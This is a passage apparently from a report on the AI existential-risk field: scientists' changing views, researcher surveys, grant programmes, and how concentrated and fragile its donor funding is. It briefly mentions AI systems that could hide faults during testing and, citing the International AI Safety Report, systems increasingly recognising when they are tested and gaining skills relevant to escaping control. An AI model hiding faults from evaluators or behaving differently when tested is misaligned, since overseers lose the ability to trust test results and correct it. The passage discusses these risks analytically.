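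The winners included respected AI scientists such as Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Manuela Veloso, a past president. Francesca Rossi, who won $275,000, was president of the field's main international conference organisation. Most projects concerned problems that a sceptic could also care about, such as how a system can notice that it is in an unfamiliar situation. MIRI received $250,000 for work on superintelligence, and appearing on the same list as Dietterich and Veloso may have improved its standing more than the money did.

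FLI ran the competition quickly and mostly with volunteers, which caused problems. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the long proposals and FLI's advice to ask for less than $100,000 had put them off. It also noticed that deep learning, the technique behind the sudden progress, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

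### FHI as reviewer and winner

Khatchadourian reports that FHI helped evaluate the proposals submitted to Musk's programme. FHI then received the largest award, $1.5 million for a joint centre with Cambridge to study AI policy. It was the only centre grant, and the most that FLI had planned to give any centre.

The people involved were connected in other ways too. Bostrom sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as Conn (2015) mentions in *From The New Yorker*, an article for FLI's website. Tallinn had helped found both FLI and CSER, the Cambridge partner. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at FHI in 2014, was closely involved in running the competition. Russell, who won the largest project grant, also advised FLI.

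A research council would normally bar reviewers from judging proposals from their own institution and record that it had done so. FLI promised confidential expert review "similar to that employed by all major U.S. scientific funding agencies". But neither the call for proposals nor FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) contains a rule on conflicts of interest. FLI kept its outside reviewers' names secret, as is common, so no one else can check who judged FHI's proposal.

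FHI's staff may have judged only other people's projects and left the decision about the centre to others. The field was also tiny in 2015, and a panel with no ties to any applicant would have included few people who had thought about the subject. Representatives of Open Philanthropy attended the final meeting and were satisfied that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety groups. Their account is useful, but Open Philanthropy was paying for part of the round and had an interest in its reputation. Some applicants had told Open Philanthropy's technical advisers they were concerned about the panel's composition.

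The most likely harm was to the field's credibility. FHI and CSER were obvious candidates for a centre on AI policy, and an independent panel might well have chosen them. FLI could easily have published a rule, and that would have answered any suspicion that friends were sharing out Musk's money.

### Hinton's change of mind

That same year, Bostrom spoke at the Royal Society in London to some of the most technically accomplished people in AI. To suit this audience, he avoided talking about existential risk and began by saying that it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity. Then he asked his listeners to think about the ethical design of what they were building.

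It did not go especially well. One man objected that people could not even control computer worms, so they could not contain advanced AI and would have to work with it or for it. Bostrom answered that people tended to think the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that both views excused them from making an effort.

The keynote speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing deep learning and was then working for Google. Khatchadourian overheard him telling Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He believed governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

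In 2015, Hinton already accepted one of Bostrom's main premises, but he thought the machines were at least 55 years away and that he would not live to see them.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind. Two days later he publicly revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

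He had two main reasons. The first was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, held far more general knowledge than any person, although they had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He concluded that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. The second was that digital systems could share what they learned. Thousands of copies of a network can each study different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy learns what the others did. People have to pass on knowledge through speech and writing, which is much slower.

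The first reason is open to question because an artificial connection is much simpler than a real one, and because a language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to talk from much less language. The second reason is harder to dispute because engineers already train networks this way.

A scientist's estimate of the risk from machines more intelligent than people depends heavily on when she expects them to arrive. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that such machines would cause a catastrophe. If she gives them a 5% chance of arriving within thirty years, the risk over that period is 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. If she raises the 5% to 60%, the risk becomes 18%, even though she has not changed her mind about whether anyone could control them. The numbers are invented, but Hinton's two sets of statements follow this pattern closely.

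Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun, changed his mind at about the same time. He has said he already knew the arguments about AI safety but considered the danger remote. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but by the summer of 2023 he thought it could take between a few years and a couple of decades.

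### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories. Several hundred others signed, including many professors of computer science and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

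The organisers needed no meeting and offered no grants to those who signed. They left out questions that might divide people who shared the basic concern, such as when the danger would arrive or what governments should do. FLI had used the same method in 2015, but it had also left out the word "extinction" to get signatures, while the organisers made that word central to their sentence eight years later.

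The statement made it very difficult to claim that only cranks worried about extinction, but it supplied no new evidence that the worry was justified. The phrase "global priority" is also vague enough that one signatory could have had a 1% risk in mind and another 50%.

Critics were suspicious of the executives who signed, because a company that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising it, and because strict rules might burden smaller competitors more than large ones. These are good reasons to discount the executives' signatures, but they don't apply to most of the professors, who had nothing to sell.

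### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers close to the existential-risk institutes ran several surveys. Unlike open letters, which attract people who agree with them, surveys can in principle reach everyone.

| When | People invited | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 549 people from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the most-cited authors | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
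| 2016 | 1,634 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| 2022 | About 4,300 authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% (median) |
| 2023 | About 18,500 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% (median) |

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the first of these surveys. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their sample included people attending a conference on general-purpose AI, who were presumably keen on the idea. The most-cited researchers who replied gave a later date, 2050, and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 8%.

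Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran the other three with various colleagues. They invited everyone who had recently published at the chosen conferences, a much better way to reach ordinary AI researchers. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave human extinction as the example of the worst.

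The answers are less precise than they look. Grace and her colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made of tasks, so the dates should be close. In 2023 the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. Forecasts that depend this much on the wording of the question do not reflect a firm opinion about the date.

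The low response rate is another problem, because worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. If none of the researchers who didn't answer shared that worry, the lower figure would fall to about 6% of everyone invited. The true share is very probably somewhere between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the survey.

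In 2015 AI Impacts received $49,310 from FLI's programme and $8,700 from FHI, so it was not a neutral polling company. Its staff had no obvious way to make thousands of strangers give alarming answers, but they chose the questions, and giving human extinction as an example may have led respondents to consider something they would not have thought of themselves.

In the table, the median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, even though by 2023 they expected human-level AI to arrive 14 years sooner than respondents had predicted in 2016. Many researchers therefore seem to have been moderately worried for years before famous ones, such as Hinton and Bengio, publicly expressed concern in 2023.

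### What changed their minds

The argument that AI could be dangerous was the oldest means of persuasion. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Good described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s. The Asilomar panel reviewed the idea in 2009 and was not persuaded. Bostrom made the case more carefully, but Hinton had apparently accepted the crucial step about control by 2015 and continued his work. Since scientists had heard the argument for decades without acting on it, the argument alone cannot explain why they acted when they did.

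Eminent allies helped in a more limited way. Martin Rees, Stephen Hawking and Tegmark were physicists, and an AI researcher could object that they knew nothing about AI. Their support did make it less embarrassing to attend a meeting, and Tegmark organised the most important one. Russell had more credibility with AI researchers because many of them had learned AI from his textbook. But he was already a leading figure in the field in 2009, when his colleagues' scepticism prevailed.

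The first careful survey came in 2016, after the Puerto Rico letter, so surveys cannot have caused the earlier shift. Researchers may have learned from the surveys that their private doubts were common. No scientist as prominent as Hinton has given a survey as the reason for changing his mind.

Of the possible explanations, progress in AI fits the dates best. Deep learning began to succeed between the sceptical meeting in 2009 and the receptive one in 2015, and GPT-4 appeared a few weeks before Hinton's announcement. Selman, Hinton and Bengio all named progress as their reason. People are not always reliable about why they changed their minds, and the same progress brought press attention and enormous corporate investment, which also make a subject seem important. But the sceptics had objected that AI was too far away, so they had reason to reconsider when it seemed to come closer.

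Faster progress frightened only scientists who already believed that advanced machines would be hard to control. LeCun saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio and understood it as well as they did, but he remained unworried. The institutes had preserved and developed the argument that such machines would be hard to control when few others cared about it, and this is their strongest claim to having influenced the outcome.

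### Was agreement bought?

A sceptic could argue that 300 AI researchers became interested in a subject most of their field had dismissed because a billionaire offered $10 million for research on it. Five of the 25 members of the 2009 panel won awards. Dietterich, Veloso, David Parkes and Michael Wellman got $200,000 each, and Selman got $24,950.

FLI had anticipated that researchers might repackage mainstream projects to fit its call, and its published answers to applicants said it would not fund such proposals. A year and a half after the awards, Open Philanthropy had nevertheless become more concerned that some researchers nominally worked on AI safety while continuing what they would have done anyway. A researcher can easily describe an old project in new words, and a funder who is not an expert may take a long time to notice.

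The order of events does not support the larger charge that money created the agreement. The letter came before the gift, and Selman described the change of opinion before anyone could apply for a grant. The awards were also too small to sway a leading professor. Many of the projects lasted three years and had an average budget of around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. Eight of the grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, who did not need persuading. 88% of applicants got nothing, and there is no sign that all the signatories among them withdrew their names from the letter.

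The most prominent converts did not depend on this money. Hinton had grown rich by selling a company to Google, and he left his job there before giving his warnings. Bengio had some connection to the money, because Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017. But the Canadian government gave the institute far more, and he did not become alarmed until six years later, so the grant probably did not change his mind.

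Money may have influenced younger researchers more, because students choosing a subject have to consider where the jobs will be, whereas professors with secure posts can ignore a new source of grants. Grants also paid for the organisations that collected scientists' agreement and made it public. Open Philanthropy, for instance, was a major funder of the Center for AI Safety. It is fair to say, then, that donors paid to publicise concern that scientists already had, which is much less sinister than paying them to be concerned.

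### Scientists who still disagree

LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and have little grasp of the physical world or ability to plan in it. He also denies that an intelligent machine would want to take over. He argues that people seek power because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can build machines with other goals and with guardrails, improving them step by step as they did with aircraft.

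Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that finds power useful for some other goal, not one that enjoys power. LeCun's real disagreement with him is about engineering. The comparison with aircraft is sound if designers can find and correct bad goals while the failures are still small, but not if a capable system could hide its faults during testing or do irreparable damage the first time it failed.

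Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised deep learning for years, agrees with LeCun that language models are unreliable and will not become generally intelligent just by being made larger. But he wants governments to regulate AI strictly, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter from FLI calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A scientist can reject the forecasts of the existential-risk institutes and still support some of the policies they favour.

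The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on what AI systems can do in a laboratory. They expect companies and governments to adopt AI over decades, as they did electricity, and to learn to manage it along the way. They also distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, for much the same reasons that a research council's reviewers might.

Some defenders of AI safety have handled disagreement badly. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) usefully sorted the sceptics' objections into six groups, but he compared the more extreme sceptics to people who deny climate change. He pointed to a consensus among AI safety researchers, but most people enter that field because they are already worried, so their agreement is unsurprising. Climate scientists can also test their theories against a century of measurements, while Yampolskiy conceded that nobody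 can yet test a superintelligent system.

His argument about conflicts of interest was stronger. An AI researcher whose salary and shares depend on rapid progress has a financial incentive to believe that progress is safe. That incentive is much larger than any FLI could offer for believing the opposite, and it makes Hinton's departure from Google more persuasive. It doesn't settle who is right, because LeCun's arguments would be just as good or bad if he had no financial stake.

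In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers considered whether AI might escape human control and suggested telling the public not to worry. After a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, governments asked Bengio to chair a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 100 experts worked on the second *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They concluded that existing systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working without supervision. They disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. They also found that systems had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

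## What happens when a few donors supply most of the money

The field gained allies among the scientists who warned about extinction in 2023, but most of its money still came from a few people who had grown rich in technology. One married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna, gave more than all the others combined. They keep their charitable wealth in a foundation called Good Ventures, which held about $10 billion, according to Observer. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving researches and recommends.

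### How concentrated the money is

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology media and a critic of the field, published a map of its funding. She attributed 71% of the money, about $2.03 billion of $2.88 billion, to Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2025) had reported her claim that a small circle of donors had spent over $1 billion on existential risk from AI. Besides Moskovitz, she named Jaan Tallinn; Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

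Her total is a poor measure of any single year because it adds together past grants, transfers between organisations and projected spending. Suppose Coefficient gives $10 million to a fund that passes it on to three institutes. Counting both steps gives $20 million, but the institutes received only $10 million. Projected grants may never be made.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an independent tally, gives separate estimates for 2025 and 2026. The table leaves out two small funds for which the bulletin has only one figure.

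| Funder | Given for AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Tallinn's grant programme | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
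| Manifund, an open platform for small grants | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund started in 2026 | None | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | None | $4 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1,780 million |
| Coefficient's share | 74% | 56% |

These figures have weaknesses too. Coefficient's $400 million covers only the grants on its own public list, so its true share may be higher. Some money appears in two rows. Longview's figure for 2026 was calculated by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. But the tally and Weiss-Blatt's map, which use very different methods, both put Coefficient's share of the money up to 2025 at nearly three-quarters. The fall to 56% depends on other funders spending the amounts forecast in the bulletin.

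Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the funders' squared shares. A field with one funder scores 1, and a field with ten equal funders scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

On Weiss-Blatt's figures, Coefficient's 71% share alone adds 0.71² = 0.504 to the index. The other 29% would add almost nothing if it came from countless tiny donors, and 0.29² = 0.084 if it came from a single donor, for a total of 0.588. The field's funding is therefore as concentrated as if it came from between 1.7 and 2 equal funders, however many names are on the map. In the table, the index is 0.57 for 2025, or about 1.8 equal funders, and 0.38 for 2026, or about 2.6.

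If a donor with a 71% share cuts its grants by 30%, the field loses 0.71 × 0.30 = 21% of its income. The other donors together would have to give 73% more to make up for it.

The index measures only shares, so it can fall even when the field loses money. If Coefficient had given half as much in 2025, the index would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.39, but the field would have lost 37% of its money. Unless they think the field already has too much money, critics who want less concentration should want other donors to give more.

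### Donors who get poorer together

Having several donors protects an institute only if they don't all run short at once. The field's donors might well do so.

Tallinn made money from Skype and cryptocurrency and led early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic. He put $25 million into Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021, according to Salon (2024), and is now one of the company's largest shareholders, according to Shapira's *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Buterin's fortune is in ether, Ethereum's currency. Elon Musk, whose gift paid for most of FLI's first grants, held about 6.42 billion shares in SpaceX in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*.

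Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic, and they moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites two very different Forbes estimates of its size: $500 million in November 2025 and, later, up to 0.8% of the company. If the stake was still 0.8% when Anthropic went public at a $1.5 trillion valuation, it was worth about $12 billion, more than the total Observer found in Good Ventures. The rest of Good Ventures' money looks safer, since its latest tax filing lists hundreds of public stocks.

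In 2022, ether and shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, each lost almost two-thirds of their value. The fortunes of Tallinn, Buterin and Moskovitz came from different sources, but all three fell that year.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each funder's giving typically rises or falls by σ from one year to the next. Let *H* be the Herfindahl index and ρ the correlation between any two funders' giving, which is 0 if their changes are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The typical change in the field's total income is then

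σ × √(*H* + ρ(1 − *H*)).

With σ at an assumed 30%, the formula gives:

| Funders | Unrelated fortunes (ρ = 0) | Closely related fortunes (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal funders | 21% | 28% |
| Ten equal funders | 9% | 26% |

Going from two funders to ten more than halves the risk to a field's income if the funders' fortunes are unrelated, but hardly reduces it if they are closely related. One new donor from an industry unrelated to AI, such as cement, would therefore do more to stabilize that income than several more who made their money in AI.

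Donors also tend to reach similar conclusions about whom to fund, since they read the same research and hire from the same small group. Nick Beckstead worked at FHI, then investigated grants for Open Philanthropy, and then ran Bankman-Fried's fund. Longview advises many donors. It is sensible for a funder to follow another's grant if the other has already done the checking, but when one funder rejects an institute, the others may rely on the same judgement.

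A reasonable argument for holding AI shares anyway is that if AI progresses quickly, the shares rise and the donor has more to spend when the danger is greatest. If progress stalls, the donor is poorer, but safety research is less urgent. A commenter on a draft of Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, made a similar point about a crash in AI companies' value. Chen, who founded Manifund, had asked how likely the leading companies were to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Another commenter reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher.

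The argument works only if share prices rise and fall with the danger from AI. Chen points out that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's system, which would ruin Anthropic's shareholders without making AI any safer. A price war could have the same effect. Research groups also can't close for two years and reopen with the same staff when the market recovers, so even a temporary crash could do lasting harm.

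### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's largest award to FHI had been worth at most £13.4 million over three years.

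Applicants to the fund's first open call had about three weeks to write a proposal. The fund gave around a hundred people budgets from which they could recommend grants on their own judgement. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Some recipients were themselves funders or advisers to donors, including Longview, which received $17.9 million according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in The Stanford Review that is hostile to the movement.

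Early that November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which did not have the money because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use it. Beckstead and his colleagues at the Future Fund resigned on 10 November, writing that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

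The hundred or so people who recommended where the money should go made no difference to this risk, because all the money came from the same source.

Recipients did not get grants they had been promised, and some had already hired people or signed leases because they expected the money. FTX's bankruptcy estate, the managers who collect what a failed company owns and pay its creditors, could also demand back money that had already arrived. Under American law, an estate can often recover payments from the two years before the bankruptcy if the company made them to defraud its creditors, or made them while insolvent without getting fair value in return. A supplier who sold FTX desks in good faith can usually keep the payment, but a charity that accepted a gift in good faith has a weaker defence because it gave FTX nothing in return.

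Suppose a donor promised an institute $1 million in two equal payments. The institute received the first in March 2022 and had spent $300,000 of it on salaries by November, leaving $200,000. Its director expected the second payment in the spring. After the collapse, that payment would not arrive, and the estate might claim all of the first. If it did, the institute would owe $300,000 more than it had, even though its finances had looked sound in October.

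In December 2022 FTX's bankruptcy estate invited recipients to return money voluntarily and warned them that passing it on to another charity would not protect them from a claim. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had already said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled some of FHI's and GPI's money, later agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million. The estate also sued Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong, for about $5 million, and sought records from the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received.

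Returning the money was fair to FTX's customers, who had lost their savings and had never agreed to pay for AI research. But some charities then had to find other money for work they had already finished. Others left the money unspent until they knew whether the estate would claim it.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants, and SFF offered them its fast-track process. But Open Philanthropy had also lost much of its expected income when technology shares fell, and it now had many more applicants for what remained. That same month it paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and the effective-altruism community while it worked out how much stricter its grantmaking needed to be. Even an institute that had never taken money from FTX could therefore have its next grant delayed.

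FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to pay creditors.

### When a large funder changes its mind

A solvent funder can also cause trouble by changing what it supports. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop supporting several smaller areas of its work. Lightcone, which runs a conference venue in Berkeley, lost one of its main sources of income, and late that year it asked the public for $3 million. No other donor as large as Good Ventures was ready to replace it.

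The change was partly reversed in 2026, when Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, announced Lightcone Commons. Its first donors include Moskovitz and Tallinn, according to the bulletin.

MIRI had more time to adapt. Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant in 2020 covered two years, and no grant of that size followed. But in 2021 MIRI received its two largest private gifts, both in cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave tokens worth about $15.6 million, and Buterin gave ether worth about $4.4 million. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year through 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025.

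These gifts helped MIRI go six years without a public fundraising campaign. During that time it moved from mathematical research to warning the public and politicians, which might have been hard if its grants had been restricted to the earlier work. In December 2025 it appealed to the public again, with a target of $6 million, and SFF promised to match the first $1.6 million.

MIRI is an encouraging example of relying on a few large donors, but it was lucky in when they gave. Its largest donations came in the spring of 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were close to their peak. The same tokens would have been worth far less at the end of 2022.

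Sudden increases in funding can also cause problems. If Coefficient spends $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, its budget will be two and a half times the previous year's. One of its grants, up to $160 million for a new research non-profit called Resolution, is more than four times SFF's total giving in 2025. Groups that expand on such money need the funding to continue, and the larger they grow, the fewer other donors could replace it.

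### Waiting for the AI companies' shares

Much of the money that institutes hope for next belongs to employees of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would hold an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. Before an IPO, employees may be very rich on paper but find it hard to sell enough shares to make a large donation.

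By late November 2026 only Anthropic had gone public. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed its own listing because its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought going public would be unwise for now.

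Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explains that Anthropic's charitable money comes through three channels.

| Channel | Estimated value | How firm it is | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company has already transferred the shares | No timetable |
| Shares that employees have pledged, with the company's match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Half the staff take part, and the company adds one or three shares for each one pledged | Mostly from spring 2027 |
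| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding | Mostly up to a year after the listing |

The first two channels together were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Within a few days the price fell to $87.64, which cut their value by $12 billion to about $144 billion, although no one had changed a pledge. A further 80% fall in the price would leave $29 billion.

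Even so, if just 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, it would be $1.44 billion, over two and a half times what the funders in the table gave in 2025. But nobody knows whether AI safety will get 10% or almost nothing, and the founders have not chosen recipients. The company's recent gifts include $500,000 for a food bank and other local causes in San Francisco, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes global poverty and animal welfare charities preparing to compete for the staff's donations.

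The money will also take time to arrive. Most employees agreed not to sell their shares freely for up to 180 days after the listing, a restriction called a lock-up. It could last until mid-May 2027 or end earlier. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so a few could already have made donations. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year. After that, donors may put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them the tax benefit immediately but have no annual deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

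A director who hires in December 2026 in the expectation of these gifts is taking the same kind of risk as the groups that hired on FTX's promises. An important difference is that Anthropic has real products and has published its accounts, while FTX was a fraud. But the salaries would still start before the money arrived, and the size of the gifts would depend on one share price.

The new donors would make the field look less concentrated, since a thousand employees who each gave the same amount would have a Herfindahl index of only 0.001. But while they all held only Anthropic shares, the correlation between their fortunes would be close to 1, and the formula would give nearly the same risk as for a single donor. They would be much safer funders after selling their shares and buying other assets.

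There may also be too few places to send the money. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay about political advocacy, Leicht warned that newly rich employees would find only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington. They could give those groups more than the groups could use well, or hold back. Research institutes face a similar problem. FHI, for example, could not hire fast enough to spend its largest award.

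### What a few large funders do well

Checking a grant properly takes time and skill. According to the bulletin, Coefficient has 70 full-time staff working on AI safety, Longview has 13 and SFF has 8. A donor who gives $20,000 a year can't employ one. If Coefficient's specialists are good at identifying promising projects, splitting its money among a hundred amateur donors might make the field's income steadier but lead to worse grant decisions.

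Smaller funds may not check applicants thoroughly enough. The blogger thezvi (2025), who has helped SFF choose its grants three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In 2021 he had struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than SFF could support.

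Another advantage is that a single donor who likes an idea can pay for it within days, while research councils usually need months. Projects such as Kulveit's pandemic forecasts at FHI need a quick decision, although in his case a willing funder was not enough.

A rich funder can back ideas that most reviewers dislike, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. Several of the institutes might never have opened without donors like Tallinn, who thought the subject was important before most AI scientists did.

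These are strong arguments for having some large, expert funders, but weaker ones for having only one, because even a very good funder makes mistakes. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 40% of the unusual projects that deserve support. With one funder, those projects get nothing. With three funders who judge independently, all three reject only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the deserving projects. If the second and third funders follow the first, the figure stays at 40%.

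### Ways to spread the risk

SFF tries to have several people judge independently how one donor's money should be spent. Tallinn started it in 2019, and its 2026 round offered $20 million to $40 million. Shapira, one of that year's recommenders, describes a main group of six people, with three more choosing projects that protect freedom and another three choosing projects that spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

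Each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each organisation, given what that organisation has already received. A computer program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend small amounts on whatever each values most. Tallinn can give some recommenders more to spend than others before he makes the final decision.

Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each. One thinks a strange mathematical project is the best use of money in the round, and the other two think it is worthless. A council that averaged their scores would reject it. Under SFF's method, the enthusiast can spend her share on it while the other two spend theirs elsewhere. The method was designed for this case, and it suits a field in which good judges disagree. But it also lets one badly mistaken enthusiast get a bad project funded.

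SFF divides grant decisions among a dozen people, but Tallinn still provides the money. Coefficient, by contrast, is looking for more donors, and Open Philanthropy argued in a newsletter that AI safety needed more philanthropic funding. New donors would make Coefficient's income safer, but if its staff chose all the grants, an institute they disliked would be no better off.

Lightcone Commons combines several donors with several recommenders. It uses SFF's method and plans four rounds a year, so a rejected applicant can try again within months. Its expected budget for 2026 is $20 million, 2% of Coefficient's. A smaller experiment, grantmaking.ai, opened a $1 million round in July 2026 with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. It also publishes a list of funding opportunities where people can post their evaluations. This saves donors from repeating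 each other's work, but it could encourage them to copy each other's mistakes.

Matching grants give an institute a reason to find new supporters. SFF's offer to MIRI matched the first $1.6 million in public donations dollar for dollar. If the public gives less than the matching limit, the institute also loses a matching dollar for each dollar it fails to raise. Small donors may also reasonably ask whether the large donor would have given the money anyway.

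Longer grants slow the loss of income when a funder leaves. If a funder that supplies 71% of the field's money makes only one-year grants and then stops, nearly all of that money can disappear within a year. If it makes three-year grants and a third of them end each year, the field loses about 24% of its income in the first year, 47% by the second and the full 71% by the third. Directors then have time to find other donors or to close projects in an orderly way. But longer grants help only if the funder can still pay them, and FTX's collapse left some grantees without money they had been promised.

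Some ways to protect an institute cost donors nothing extra. A funder can pay more of a grant at the start, and an institute that receives shares or cryptocurrency can sell them at once. The institute may miss a large gain by selling, but it will know how many months of salaries it can pay. Its staff's income already depends on donors who own the same assets, so keeping them would add to the risk.

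## What governments and AI companies pay for

A government's research budget does not shrink when ether or Meta's shares fall, so public money could steady the field's income more than money from another technology investor could. For years, little public money went to AI safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) showed some interest in 2015 but did not open its own programme until February 2023. Britain, Canada and Germany began funding large projects after famous AI scientists warned of extinction. AI companies now give money too, sometimes to the same funds as governments.

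### The NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy

The NSF called its programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system has parts that learn from data. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects at American universities and non-profit research organisations, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and large ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million, a quarter of the planned total.

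Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would be safe, and propose a way to test this. A team might promise, for example, that a delivery drone would stay two metres away from people on 99.99% of flights as long as the wind was below 40 kilometres an hour. The NSF ruled out projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate, as well as research on protecting systems from attackers.

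NSF staff usually asked three to ten outside experts to review each proposal. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could read the proposals and the unsigned reviews, but the NSF made the decisions. It barred the two donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

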